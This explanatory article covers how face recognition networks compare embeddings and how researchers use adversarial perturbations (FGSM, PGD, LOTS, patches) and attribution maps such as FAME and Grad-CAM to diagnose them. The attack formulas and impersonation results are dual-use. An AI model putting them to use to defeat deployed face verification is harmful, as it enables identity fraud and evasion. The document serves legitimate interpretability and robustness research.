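# Diagnosing Face Recognition Models with Adversarial Perturbations

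## How a face recognition network compares faces, and what an adversarial perturbation is

Face recognition is the automatic comparison of face images, either to identify a person or to check whether two images show the same person. People use it to unlock phones, border agencies use it to compare travellers with their passport photographs, and police forces use it to search collections of mugshots. The comparison is made by a neural network, a function with millions of adjustable numbers that developers set by training it on labelled photographs. For any pair of faces, the network produces a single number, the similarity score. A high score may result from the shape of the eyes, the jaw, glasses present in both images or similar lighting, and nobody can tell which from the score alone.

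Researchers can learn more by changing an image and seeing how the score changes. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input that someone computes or searches for in order to change the network's answer. Attackers can use these perturbations to defeat a system in use, while researchers use them to find out what a model's score depends on.

### From photograph to embedding

*A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense strategies* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2025) describes the steps that prepare a photograph for comparison. First, a detector, usually a neural network, locates the face and draws a box around it. An alignment step then finds landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth, and shifts, turns and scales the face to a standard position. In FaceNet, a well-known network, alignment raised accuracy from 98.87% to 99.63%, which removed about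 two thirds of the errors. Alignment also helps with diagnosis, because a given pixel position falls on roughly the same part of the face in every aligned frontal image.

The recognition network receives the aligned crop and turns it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the face. In the widely used design that Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, introduced, the crop measures 112 by 112 pixels, alignment uses five facial points, and the embedding has 512 numbers. To compare two images $x_1$ and $x_2$ with embeddings $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$, the system computes the cosine of the angle between the embeddings:

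$$s(x_1, x_2) = \frac{\varphi_1 \cdot \varphi_2}{\|\varphi_1\|\,\|\varphi_2\|}$$

This similarity score runs from -1 to 1, and a higher score means the network represents the two faces as more alike. Dividing by the lengths of the embeddings leaves only their directions, so each face corresponds to a point on a sphere in 512 dimensions.

Training determines where on the sphere a face lands. Deng and colleagues train the network to sort photographs by identity, with a collection of up to 5.8 million images of 85,000 people. Each identity $j$ in the training set has its own direction, which serves as a kind of centre, and $\theta_j$ is the angle between an image's embedding and that centre. For an image of person $y$, the loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

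$$L = -\log \frac{e^{r\cos(\theta_y + m)}}{e^{r\cos(\theta_y + m)} + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{r\cos\theta_j}}$$

with a scale $r$ of 64 and a margin $m$ of 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. The margin makes the task harder than it needs to be. An image 30 degrees from its own centre counts as though it lay almost 59 degrees away, so training goes on pulling it inward when an ordinary loss would already be close to zero. Images of one person end up tightly bunched, with clear gaps between people. Developers then discard the centres and keep the embedding network, which they can apply to faces that were not in the training set.

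This loss doesn't specify which features of a photograph the network should use. Any property that separates the training identities will lower it, even one that isn't part of the face. The 512 numbers in the embedding also have no labels. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested whether individual units had meaning in networks trained on handwritten digits and everyday photographs. They collected the images that activated a single unit most strongly, did the same for random mixtures of units, and found the two sets equally coherent. If face networks behave the same way, reading an embedding number by number is unlikely to explain a match.

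### Thresholds and error rates

A face recognition system declares that two images show the same person when their similarity score is above a threshold, which differs between networks. *RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) computed the best threshold for each of 15 networks on a standard set of photographs. Its thresholds are squared distances between embeddings of length one, which equal $2 - 2s$, where $s$ is the similarity score. Converted to similarity scores, the thresholds are about 0.28 for a public ArcFace network and 0.42 for a public version of FaceNet, so a score of 0.35 would count as a match on ArcFace but not on FaceNet.

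In verification, the system decides whether two images show the same person. In identification, it compares one image, the probe, with a gallery of many people and returns any likely matches. Both tasks use the same pairwise scores, and evaluators describe both in terms of genuine pairs, which show the same person twice, and impostor pairs, which show two different people. The false accept rate is the share of impostor pairs that score above the threshold, and the genuine accept rate is the share of genuine pairs that do. Raising the threshold lowers both rates.

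The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes a dispute over the confidence cutoff. The American Civil Liberties Union ran Amazon's Rekognition at its default cutoff of 80% and found that it matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots of other people. Amazon replied that its documentation recommended 99% for uses such as law enforcement.

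A genuine accept rate therefore means little without the corresponding false accept rate. *Unravelling Robustness of Deep Learning based Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks* (Goswami, Ratha and colleagues, 2018) compared 2,344 images with 2,344 others, for about 5.5 million scores, and reported that the VGG-Face network accepted 54.3% of genuine pairs at a false accept rate of 1%. Evaluations today are much stricter. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests algorithms submitted by companies and universities, uses a default false accept rate of one in a million, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. At that setting, the algorithm ranked 112th of more than 350 missed 1.08% of genuine pairs of border photographs. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the best system as of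 March 2026 missed about one genuine pair in 500 when matching mugshots, but about one in 30 when matching a kiosk photograph to a visa image.

Identification needs an even stricter threshold, because each person in the gallery is another chance for a false match. At one false match per million comparisons, a search through 1.6 million mugshots would return one or two wrong people on average. The best system that the Federation of American Scientists cites for a gallery of that size returned a false match in about one search in 300. If the comparisons were independent, that would be about two false matches per billion comparisons.

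Changing the threshold cannot fix every error. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, tested algorithms submitted to NIST on photographs of twins, using thresholds that accepted one in 10,000 ordinary impostor pairs. Five of the most accurate algorithms wrongly matched more than 99% of identical-twin pairs and around 80% of same-sex fraternal twins. A threshold high enough to separate the twins would also have rejected too many genuine pairs for the system to be useful. The network measures how alike two faces look, which usually, but not always, indicates whether they belong to the same person.

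### The perturbation as an optimisation problem

Take a genuine pair, an image $x$ and a reference image $x_r$ of the same person. Some change $\delta$ to the pixels of $x$ will lower the score more than any other change of the same size. To make "size" precise, researchers fix a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the largest change that the search may make, and look for

$$\delta^* = \underset{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}{\arg\min}\; s(x + \delta,\, x_r)$$

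The condition under the arg min limits the change in each pixel value to at most $\varepsilon$. Another common choice limits the overall length of the change, $\|\delta\|_2$, so a few pixels can change a lot if the rest barely change. For an impostor pair, one looks instead for the change that raises the score most. One can also look for the smallest change that alters the answer, as Szegedy and colleagues did when they first described adversarial examples. Yang and colleagues find the smallest sufficient $\varepsilon$ for each pair of faces by trying larger and smaller values until they close in on it.

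Solving the problem exactly is out of reach for a large network, but the gradient gives a good start. The gradient $\nabla_x s$ lists, for every pixel value, how fast the score rises as that value rises. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed spending the whole budget in one step, with every value moving by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction helps. Their fast gradient sign method, written to lower a similarity score, is

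$$x_{\text{adv}} = x - \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x s(x, x_r)\big)$$

This would be the best possible step if the score were a linear function of the pixels. It is not, and the gradient measured at the start goes stale along the way. Projected gradient descent therefore takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient at each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t - \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x s(x^t, x_r)\big)\Big)$$

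Here $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any value more than $\varepsilon$ from the original back to the nearest value within $\varepsilon$ of it.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) tested how good the perturbations found by this method are, using classifiers of handwritten digits and small colour photographs. For each of several images, they started the search from 100,000 random points within the budget. The searches ended in different places but at very similar values of the loss, with no extreme outliers. This is reassuring, but the paper acknowledges that isolated perturbations with much higher loss could still exist where a gradient search does not find them. The same limitation applies to robust accuracy, the share of cases that a network still gets right after an adversarial search within a given budget. Their best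 network for the colour photographs had a robust accuracy of 46%, and a better search could only lower that figure.

### Why a tiny change can move the score

An example with round numbers shows why the coordination of the change matters more than its size. An aligned crop has 112 × 112 pixels with three colour values each, 37,632 values in all, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the gradient for every value has a size of 0.001, positive for some and negative for others, and let each value change by 1/255, one step on the scale of an ordinary 8-bit image. A single such change moves the score by about 0.000004, which is nothing. If all the changes push the same way, however, their effects add up:

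$$37{,}632 \times 0.001 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 0.15$$

If each value instead moves up or down at random, most of the effects cancel. The typical total then grows only with the square root of the number of values:

$$\sqrt{37{,}632} \times 0.001 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 0.0008$$

Both images differ from the original by the same amount at every pixel, but the adversarial change moves the score almost 200 times as far as the random one. It would lower a genuine pair's score from 0.40 to 0.25, below the ArcFace threshold of 0.28, while the random change would not affect the decision. The 0.15 drop is an illustration, not a prediction for any particular network, because real gradients vary from pixel to pixel and shift as the image changes.

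Goodfellow and colleagues point out that in a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, a coordinated change of $\varepsilon$ to each input shifts the output by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs even though no single input changes noticeably. Measurements by Szegedy and colleagues are consistent with this. Computed perturbations with an average size of 0.058 made a small digit classifier wrong on every image. In the same network, random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on only 5% of images. Testing a face network with random noise would therefore reveal very little about the changes that affect its score most.

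### What the researcher can see of the network

Both formulas use the gradient, which describes how the score responds to each pixel. Computing it requires white-box access, meaning access to the network's weights. Researchers have this access to the many networks that developers have published. With black-box access, as with a commercial service, they see only the outputs, so they must either search for a perturbation by trial and error or compute one on a substitute network and hope that it also works on the target.

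A perturbation made for one network can also fool another, but this transfer is only partial. Szegedy and colleagues took perturbations that fooled one digit classifier every time and applied them to a smaller classifier of the same type, which erred on 20% of the images. A diagnosis based on how one network responds to a perturbation may therefore not hold for another.

### Three questions for a diagnosis

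Researchers have used perturbations to find out which parts of an image a network relies on to match faces, which properties of the face matter, and under what conditions the network fails.

The crudest way to find which parts of a face a network relies on is to cover some of them. Goswami and colleagues did this to half the images in each of two collections. In one collection, a black band over the eyes cut the genuine accept rate of a network called LightCNN from 89.3% to 26.7%, while a beard-shaped patch cut it only to 70.7%. For a different network on the other collection, the two coverings did almost equal damage (39.1% and 39.8%, down from 61.2%). This method also requires the experimenter to choose the regions in advance, and a black band is unusual on a face. A computed perturbation doesn't require choosing regions. In *FAME*, Zhang and Günther (2026) search for pixel changes that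 alter the score, then judge how much each pixel matters by how far the search moved it. Lowering the score shows which regions support a match, and raising it shows which count against one. They trust the maps made by raising the score less, because it is hard to say which regions of two different people's faces should look most dissimilar.

A map of where a network responds does not identify the feature it responds to. If the map highlights the area around the eyes, the network could equally be relying on the shape of the eyes or on eyeglasses. To distinguish between such explanations, researchers use a face generator or simulator to change a visible property, such as age, pose or eyeglasses, while changing the rest of the face as little as possible. This is called a semantic perturbation. Its budget limits how much the property can change, whereas the budget in the formulas above limits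 how much each pixel can change.

Missed matches rise from one in 500 with mugshots to one in 30 with kiosk photographs, so the conditions in which a photograph is taken matter a great deal. But kiosk photographs differ from mugshots in viewpoint, lighting and camera all at once, so this comparison can't show how much each difference contributes. With a simulator, a researcher can vary the angle of the head and the direction of the light separately, and search for the combinations at which two images of the same person score below the match threshold.

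## What perturbations reveal inside the network

To produce a similarity score, a face network passes each image through a series of layers, 20 of them in the widely studied VGG-Face, and each layer computes its values from those of the layer before. Most layers consist of filters, small grids of weights that the network slides across the layer's input to map where a pattern occurs. Each value in such a map is the activation of one neuron. With white-box access, a researcher can record the activations for a clean face and a perturbed copy, then compare them to find where in the network they diverge and which neurons account for the difference.

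### Deviations from a normal response

Goswami and colleagues compared activations in this way in 2018, using distortions that they designed by hand. Besides the black band over the eyes and the beard-shaped patch, they covered the forehead and brows, drew black lines one pixel wide across the image, and flipped high-order bits in randomly chosen pixels, which leaves strong speckle. They began by measuring the damage to five systems, four deep networks and one commercial matcher without deep learning, on two collections called MEDS (858 frontal images) and PaSC (4,688). On PaSC, the systems accepted these percentages of genuine pairs at a false accept rate of 1%:

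| System | Clean | Grid lines | Bit noise | Brow covered | Eyes covered | Beard area covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial matcher | 40.3 | 24.3 | 19.1 | 13.0 | 0 | 6.2 |
| OpenFace | 39.4 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 6.5 | 22.6 |
| VGG-Face | 54.3 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 15.2 | 8.8 | 24.0 |
| LightCNN | 60.1 | 24.6 | 29.5 | 31.9 | 24.4 | 38.1 |
| L-CSSE | 61.2 | 43.1 | 36.9 | 29.4 | 39.1 | 39.8 |

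Here grid lines hurt VGG-Face more than covering the eyes did. On MEDS, covering the eyes did more harm, lowering the same network's score from 78.4% to 10.9%, while grid lines lowered it to 50.3%. The most harmful distortion therefore depends on the photographs as well as the network.

The lowest figures must reflect more than missed matches on distorted faces. Because half the images, chosen at random, were distorted, about a quarter of the genuine pairs contained two clean images. At its original threshold, VGG-Face would still have accepted 54.3% of those, or nearly 14% of all genuine pairs. With grid lines it accepted only 3.2% of all genuine pairs, so keeping false accepts at 1% must have required a higher threshold. Most likely, the grid lines gave images of different people similar embeddings, which would mean that the network was partly matching the lines.

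To see how the distortions affect the layers in between, the team averaged each layer's activations over 40,000 undistorted faces from a third collection. For a new image $x$, they then measured how far layer $i$ was from its average:

$$\Psi_i(x) = \sum_z \frac{|a_{iz}(x) - \mu_{iz}|}{|a_{iz}(x)| + |\mu_{iz}|}$$

Here $a_{iz}(x)$ is the activation of neuron $z$ in layer $i$, and $\mu_{iz}$ is its average. The division makes proportional changes count equally in weak and strong neurons. A neuron that rises from its average of 0.1 to 0.3 adds 0.5 to the sum, as does one that rises from 10 to 30. VGG-Face yields 20 such distances per image, and a simple classifier learned to separate 10,000 clean faces from 10,000 distorted ones using only these distances. On test sets that were half distorted, it correctly classified at least 99.7% of PaSC images and 84% to 87% of MEDS images. The most informative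 layer alone gave 95.8% on PaSC and 79.3% on MEDS.

The distortions evidently leave a strong trace well before the embedding, but the trace isn't unique to adversarial images. The classifier was trained and tested on the same five distortions, and it raised false alarms on faces in very bright or very dim light, because distance from the average measures how unusual an image is, whatever the reason.

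Goswami and colleagues found that many filter outputs "primarily encode the noise instead of the input signal". They scored each filter by how much its response differed between the clean and distorted versions of the same face, then switched off the most sensitive filters in the most affected layers. If those filters mainly passed on noise, recognition should improve without them. The correction also smoothed the image with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its 5 × 5 neighbourhood. With both steps, VGG-Face's accuracy rose from 14.6% to 24.8% on distorted PaSC images, and LightCNN's from 41.6% to 61.3% on MEDS. Across both networks and both collections, the correction recovered between a fifth and two fifths of the lost accuracy. The experiment cannot show how much of this recovery came from switching off filters, because the median filter should erase most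 one-pixel lines on its own.

Massoli, Carrara and colleagues (2019), in *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the single average with a reference point for each of 500 people. They measured an image's distance from every reference point at each of 16 stages in a network, and trained a detector on the resulting sequence of distances. They tested it on computed perturbations and reported the area under the curve, which is the chance that the detector scores a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random clean one (0.5 is guessing). The best detector averaged 0.96 for perturbations that push a face towards a chosen wrong identity. For those that only need some wrong answer, it averaged 0.82, and about 0.6 on the hardest of these. The search for such a perturbation stops as soon as the answer changes, so the image moves less far from its starting point. This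 limits the method as a diagnostic tool, because the smallest change that alters a decision is often the most informative but also the hardest to detect.

### Neurons linked to facial attributes

None of these distances shows what the deviating neurons normally respond to. In *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018) tried to identify this in VGG-Face by swapping parts of faces. For the nose, they pasted other people's noses onto a face and noted which neurons changed more than the median for their layer. Then they pasted the original nose onto other faces and noted which neurons changed no more than the median. They called a neuron a "witness" for the nose if it passed both tests, by majority vote over ten images. They did the same for each eye and for the mouth. In layers with 64 to 4,096 neurons, the procedure found fewer than 20 witnesses per attribute, and some neurons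 were witnesses for more than one attribute.

As a check, the team trained a small classifier to tell from the witnesses' activations whether an image contained the attribute. It was right 93.5% to 99% of the time on one collection and 84.5% to 97.5% on another, in every case better than a classifier that used the network's whole face descriptor layer. This is good evidence that the witnesses respond to the presence of a nose or a mouth, but recognition also requires the network to tell one person's nose or mouth from another's.

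Tao and colleagues then proposed that adversarial perturbations bypass the witnesses. A perturbed photograph still shows the same eyes, nose and mouth, so if the network names someone else, the reasoning goes, the error must come through neurons that don't correspond to anything a person would recognise. To test this they made an adjusted copy of VGG-Face, which they used as a classifier that names one of its training identities. In the copy, they reduced the strongest activations of the other neurons and increased each witness's activation $v$ to

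$$v' = \epsilon v + \left(1 - e^{-\frac{v - \min}{\beta\sigma}}\right) v$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the witnesses' activations in that layer, $\epsilon$ is 1.15 and $\beta$ is 60. An ordinary face should get the same name from both networks. If the names differ, the detector flags the image as adversarial. Across seven kinds of attack the detector caught 94% of adversarial images on average, and it wrongly flagged 9.91% of clean ones.

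Carlini (2019) replied with *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, whose abstract is the single word "No." Carlini computed perturbations against the original network, ignoring the detector, and repeated the search with new wrong identities until the adjusted copy happened to make the same mistake. This always succeeded, after a median of 25 attempts, so the detection rate fell to zero, below the detector's false alarm rate on clean faces.

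*Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (Ma, Ye and Mehnaz, 2023) reran both studies and cast further doubt on the original result. With the published code and settings, the detector caught only 19% to 66% of adversarial images, depending on the attack. Ma and colleagues could reproduce the published rates only by choosing a different $\beta$ for each attack, between 8 and 19. With $\beta$ at 5, the detector also caught all the Carlini-style examples that had got past it at 60, but this is weak support for the method. At 5, a witness three standard deviations above the minimum has its activation multiplied by 1.60, compared with 1.20 at 60, and the effect compounds from layer to layer. A copy altered this much may also classify ordinary faces differently from the original, and Ma and colleagues give no false alarm rate for that setting. They also did not repeat Carlini's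 search against the retuned detector.

The link between witnesses and attributes still holds, because it rests on the swapping experiments and the small classifiers, which Carlini did not test. The claim that adversarial inputs bypass the witnesses does not hold as a general rule, because Carlini found perturbations that still work when the witnesses are given more weight and the other neurons less. The claim could still hold for most perturbations. Carlini needed a median of 25 attempts to fool both networks, so any one attempt had roughly a 3% chance of doing so, and most perturbations did lose their effect in the adjusted copy.

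Even that may not have much to do with facial attributes. In the adjusted copy, Tao and colleagues also trimmed the edges of the non-witness maps in some layers and stretched them back to size, which could disrupt a finely tuned perturbation whatever the neurons represent. Their results fit this explanation, since strengthening the witnesses alone caught only 8% to 19% of adversarial patches and glasses, while weakening the other neurons, trimming included, caught 71% to 97%. Clean faces provide better evidence that the witnesses matter, because false alarms rose from 9.91% to 27.41% when the team left the nose witnesses out of the set.

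A witness also does not necessarily respond to only one attribute. *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification* (2020) examined the 512 units of a face network's embedding and found that differences in identity accounted for 69.1% of the variation in an average unit's response. Information about identity, gender and viewpoint was spread across the units. Most witnesses in VGG-Face are in earlier layers, which may be more specialised, but a neuron there that responds to noses could still respond to other things.

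### Turning embeddings back into faces

Reconstructing a face from its embedding is another way to see what a perturbation changed. *Deep Face Decoder* (Križaj, Plesh and colleagues, 2024) trained a second network to do this for two face recognition networks, one based on VGG-16 and one on the more accurate ResNet-50. The decoder receives only the embedding and learns to reproduce the original photograph. Its training penalises differences in pixel values, edges and the features that a face network extracts, with an extra penalty for errors in the central part of the face. The decoder cannot recover anything the recognition network has discarded. Reconstructions from VGG-16 keep much of the pose, accessories and background, while those from ResNet-50 lose most of these.

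When the researchers covered the eyes with a plain block, the decoder drew glasses. When they covered the mouth, it usually drew an open, smiling mouth. In tests like those of Goswami and colleagues, then, a band over the eyes may do more than remove information about the eyes. The network may represent the face as someone in sunglasses, and the score then reflects how it treats sunglasses. However, the decoder was trained on photographs of real faces and tends to produce similar images, so some of the glasses may come from the decoder and not from the embedding.

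The same bias complicates the result on adversarial perturbations. Križaj and colleagues used four attacks to make a classifier mistake a photograph of one person for another person, the target. They decoded the embeddings of the attacked images and gave the resulting faces back to the classifier, which then identified the original person more often, especially with VGG-16. With ResNet-50, the decoded faces sometimes took on features of the target's gender. The team concluded that the attacks hardly change the embedding and mainly affect the final layer, which assigns a name. Systems that compare embeddings have no such layer, so they should be less affected.

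Their own verification test doesn't fit this well. It compares embeddings directly, and a one-step gradient attack on one image of each genuine pair still reduced accuracy sharply. Measurements by Massoli and colleagues help to reconcile the two findings. They compared perturbations aimed at the assigned name with perturbations aimed at the embedding. On impostor pairs, perturbations that moved the embedding towards a chosen person raised the share of pairs above the threshold from 4.0% to 92.8%, while those aimed at a chosen name did not raise it at all. On genuine pairs, the two kinds had similar effects. The share below the threshold rose from 5.4% to 18.9% with perturbations aimed at the embedding and from 4.0% to 17.1% with those aimed at the name. A perturbation that changes the name can thus move a face away from its own identity without bringing it close to anyone else's. Conclusions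 about adversarial attacks drawn from decoded faces therefore depend on what the attack was computed to change.

Researchers can also perturb the embedding itself rather than the image. In *SCOUT*, Todorov, Rot and colleagues (2026) broke the 512-number embeddings of four modern networks into 8,192 features, of which about 32 are active for a typical face. They used a model that relates pictures to text to help find features that match a description such as "bald person", and kept a feature only if at least 80% of the 10,000 faces that activated it most strongly fitted the description. Adding the baldness feature to an embedding and decoding the result produced a balder face. For four other descriptions, faces from two separately trained decoders changed in the same direction, which makes it less likely that the change is an artifact of one decoder.

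A network can encode baldness without relying on it to match faces. Todorov and colleagues pushed one embedding of each genuine pair along every feature in turn, by as much as the embedding's own length. At a threshold that accepted 1% of impostor pairs, the most damaging feature raised missed matches from 0.23% to 0.73%. So no single feature decides a match under these conditions, but the conditions are lenient. A push of that length at right angles to both embeddings multiplies the similarity score by about 0.71. This would lower a score of 0.60 to 0.42, which would still count as a match at many thresholds. The same push might matter much more at a threshold that accepted only one in a million impostor pairs.

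### Where the network responds

Activations in the later layers still have a position in the image, so we can also map where the network responds most strongly. In *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations*, Claudel, Guo and Xing (2026) did this for adversarial patches, small computed images that cover part of the picture. At each position in the last feature layer, they summed the squared activations of all the filters. In their example pictures, nearly all the activation is on the patch, and a two-dimensional plot shows the embeddings moving away from those of the original face. They conclude that the patch overshadows the rest of the face.

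Claudel and colleagues' averages suggest that the face still strongly affects the similarity scores. When the patch was meant to make FaceNet match a different person, similarity to that person rose from 18% to 48%, but similarity to the real person fell only from 75% to 69%. If the patch had replaced the face as the basis for the scores, the second figure should have fallen much further. A strong response at some position may also have little effect on the score, because later steps can give it little weight. The researchers show only a handful of maps and don't measure how often the pattern occurs, so the maps are best read as illustrations.

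In *Generalizing Adversarial Explanations with Grad-CAM*, Chakraborty, Trehan and colleagues (2022) measured how much perturbations changed Grad-CAM heat maps over a whole test set. A Grad-CAM heat map weights each filter's activations by how strongly the network's answer depends on that filter, so it comes closer to showing what mattered. They trained five networks to recognise 50 people, applied one-step gradient perturbations computed on one of the networks, and scored the change in each heat map from 0 (no change) to 1 (completely dissimilar). The maps changed in every network, but in no predictable direction. The highlighted region sometimes grew, sometimes shrank, and sometimes moved to the background.

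The figures from Chakraborty and colleagues support a looser connection between this shift and the networks' failures than the causal one they argue for. The smallest perturbation changed the maps by 0.08 to 0.16 on average, yet no network lost even half a percentage point of accuracy. The largest changed the maps of ResNet50 and InceptionNet v3 by almost the same amount (0.29 and 0.30), but ResNet50 was still right 71% of the time and InceptionNet v3 only 25%. Between the two largest perturbations, InceptionNet v3 lost another ten percentage points of accuracy while its average map change stayed the same.

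## Turning a perturbation into a map of the pixels that matter

Chakraborty and colleagues perturbed images to see how heat maps changed, but a perturbation can also serve as the map. Zhang and Günther do this in FAME (Feature Activation Map Explanation), which ranks pixels by how much the search changed them. The result is an attribution map, an image that marks how much each pixel or region mattered to the network's answer.

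FAME reuses an attack called layerwise origin-target synthesis (LOTS), which Günther developed in 2016 with Andras Rozsa and Terrance Boult. Both methods search in the same way, but they differ in the goal of the search and in what the researcher keeps at the end.

### LOTS, the attack

LOTS changes a photograph until a chosen layer of the network produces a chosen output. To produce a false match, the layer is the embedding and the target is the embedding of another person's photograph. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the distance between the current embedding and the target, and each step changes the image $\bar{x}$ as follows:

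$$\bar{x} \leftarrow \bar{x} - \eta \, \frac{\nabla \mathcal{L}(\bar{x})}{\max |\nabla \mathcal{L}(\bar{x})|}$$

The step size $\eta$ is 1/255, or one brightness level. The rule divides the gradient by its largest entry, so the most influential pixel value moves by one level per step and the others move in proportion to their gradients.

The three researchers tried LOTS on systems built from VGG-Face. One system used the end-to-end network to classify each face as one of more than 2,600 people. The others compared embeddings, by straight-line distance or by cosine, at thresholds that accepted one in 1,000 impostor pairs. LOTS made the classifier give the chosen wrong name in about 98% of attempts. It succeeded every time against the systems that compared embeddings, with changes that were slightly harder to notice. Cosine comparison recognised faces more accurately than straight-line distance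 but was also easier to fool.

Part of this difference may come from the task, since a face fools the classifier only if it resembles the target more than it resembles anyone else, while a false match only requires a score above the threshold. Even so, the result is further evidence against Križaj and colleagues' suggestion that attacks should affect systems without a naming layer less.

### FAME, the explanation

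FAME applies the same update rule to the similarity score $s$. It minimises $s$ to map the regions that support a match, and $1 - s$ to map those that count against it. The embedding of the other photograph stays fixed throughout, and a second search with the roles reversed gives a map for that photograph. After 500 steps, FAME takes the absolute difference between the changed image and the original, converts it to greyscale, blurs it, and divides by the largest value:

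$$e = \frac{B_\sigma\big(|\bar{x} - x|\big)}{\max B_\sigma\big(|\bar{x} - x|\big)}$$

Here $B_\sigma$ is a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, and $e$ is a map with values from 0 to 1.

This only works because LOTS uses the raw gradient. Suppose three pixel values have gradients of 0.004, −0.001 and 0.0001. One LOTS step moves them by 1, 0.25 and 0.025 brightness levels, so before blurring the first is 40 times as bright on the map as the third. The fast gradient sign method moves all three by the same amount, so a map of the absolute changes is a uniform grey. Repeated sign steps would produce some contrast, because pixels whose gradient keeps changing sign would move back and forth, but the map would show how consistent each gradient's sign was, not how large the gradient was.

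A large change on the map means that the score is sensitive to that pixel, but not necessarily that the pixel produced the score. In a linear model, a pixel's contribution is its value times its weight, while the gradient is the weight alone. A black pixel has value zero and contributes nothing, yet it may have a large weight and appear bright on the map. Zhang and Günther therefore describe their maps as showing sensitivity.

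The method also doesn't limit the total size of the perturbation. LOTS can stop once it has produced a false match, but FAME takes all 500 steps. A pixel value that moved by the full 1/255 in the same direction each time would change by 500/255, almost twice the range from black to white. Most values will move much less, and software can clip values outside the valid range. But the steps don't shrink when further changes would achieve little, because dividing the gradient by its largest entry scales up even a tiny gradient. The final map may therefore describe how the network responds to images quite unlike the original photograph.

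Zhang and Günther compared maps made with different numbers of steps. The map is coarse after one step and settles between about 75 and 200. Beyond 300, extra steps mainly add background. Zhang and Günther used 500 because that was the original setting for LOTS, but they suggest that using fewer steps or stopping early would save time with little effect on the maps.

The blur limits how much detail a map can show. Its standard deviation is 7.7 pixels, which spreads a single changed pixel into a spot about 18 pixels wide at half its peak brightness. That is about a sixth of the width of a 112-pixel crop, so the map can highlight the region around the eyes but can't reliably separate an eyelid from the rim of glasses. In one example, Zhang and Günther compared several blur widths. With little blur, the map was noisy, though the strongest changes were already around the nose and mouth. With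 a very wide blur, the map highlighted almost the whole face.

FAME is weaker at identifying dissimilar regions because the gradient of $1 - s$ is the exact negative of the gradient of $s$. At the first step, the two searches therefore move each pixel by the same distance in opposite directions, and taking the absolute value makes the two maps identical. The final maps differ only because the searches then pass through different images. Sometimes the differences make sense. For a person wearing a scarf, the map of similar regions marked the eyes and forehead, and the map of dissimilar regions marked the covered mouth. For a frontal photograph paired with a profile, however, both maps concentrated on the bridge of the nose and the contour of the cheek, so it is hard to tell which features counted for the match and which against it.

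### Grad-CAM and the position of a feature

Grad-CAM, which Chakraborty and colleagues used for their heat maps, works from the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. The output of that layer, the feature map, is a coarse grid. In the face networks that Zhang and Günther examined, it has 7 × 7 positions, each with one activation per filter. As Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, define it, Grad-CAM computes

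$$M_{ij} = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A_{ijk}\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{hw} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y}{\partial A_{ijk}}$$

where $A_{ijk}$ is the activation of filter $k$ at position $(i,j)$, $hw$ is the number of positions, and $y$ is the answer to explain, which for a pair of faces is their similarity. The weight $\alpha_k$ is the filter's average gradient over all positions. Software then enlarges the grid $M$ to the size of the photograph.

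Grad-CAM gives each filter only one weight for the whole grid. Zhu, Yang and Chen (2019), in *Visual Explanation for Deep Metric Learning*, point out that this suits networks that average each filter's activations over the grid before producing an output, since the gradient is then the same everywhere. Face networks usually keep the positions separate and give each one its own weights. Suppose a filter raises the similarity score when it is active near the eyes and lowers it by as much when it is active near the mouth. Its average gradient could be zero, and it would then be missing from the Grad-CAM map even though it matters in both places.

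The remedy is to multiply each activation by the gradient at its own position, a variant that Zhang and Günther call element-wise Grad-CAM. Zhu and colleagues tested a closely related method on photographs of 200 bird species, using maps from a similarity network to draw a box around the bird. Grad-CAM placed the box acceptably in 16.7% of images, and their method did so in 50.6%. Grad-CAM alone reached 48.3% when they computed the gradient before dividing the embeddings by their lengths. This division gives less weight to the strongest components of the embedding, which makes the maps more scattered.

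Zhu and colleagues can also divide the similarity score among pairs of positions, one in each image. In one example, the ordinary maps highlighted the eyes and mouth of the first face but only the eyes of the second, which made it hard to tell what the network had matched. The pairwise map for the second face's mouth showed a strong response at the first face's mouth. The second face's mouth had contributed to the score, but too little compared with the eyes to show up in the ordinary map.

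Because Grad-CAM uses one weight per filter, it can highlight regions that have no effect on the answer. Taimeskhanov and colleagues showed this by training an object classifier that blocks part of the feature map after its last convolutional layer. They set to zero all the weights that connect the bottom nine of the map's 14 rows to the rest of the network, so the lowest 54 pixel rows of the photograph, 24% of its area, could not influence the answer. The classifier still included the right label among its top five guesses 87% of the time, and Grad-CAM still highlighted parts of the lowest 24%. A filter that gets a high weight from the upper part of the image has the same weight in the lower part, so Grad-CAM can highlight places there where the filter is active.

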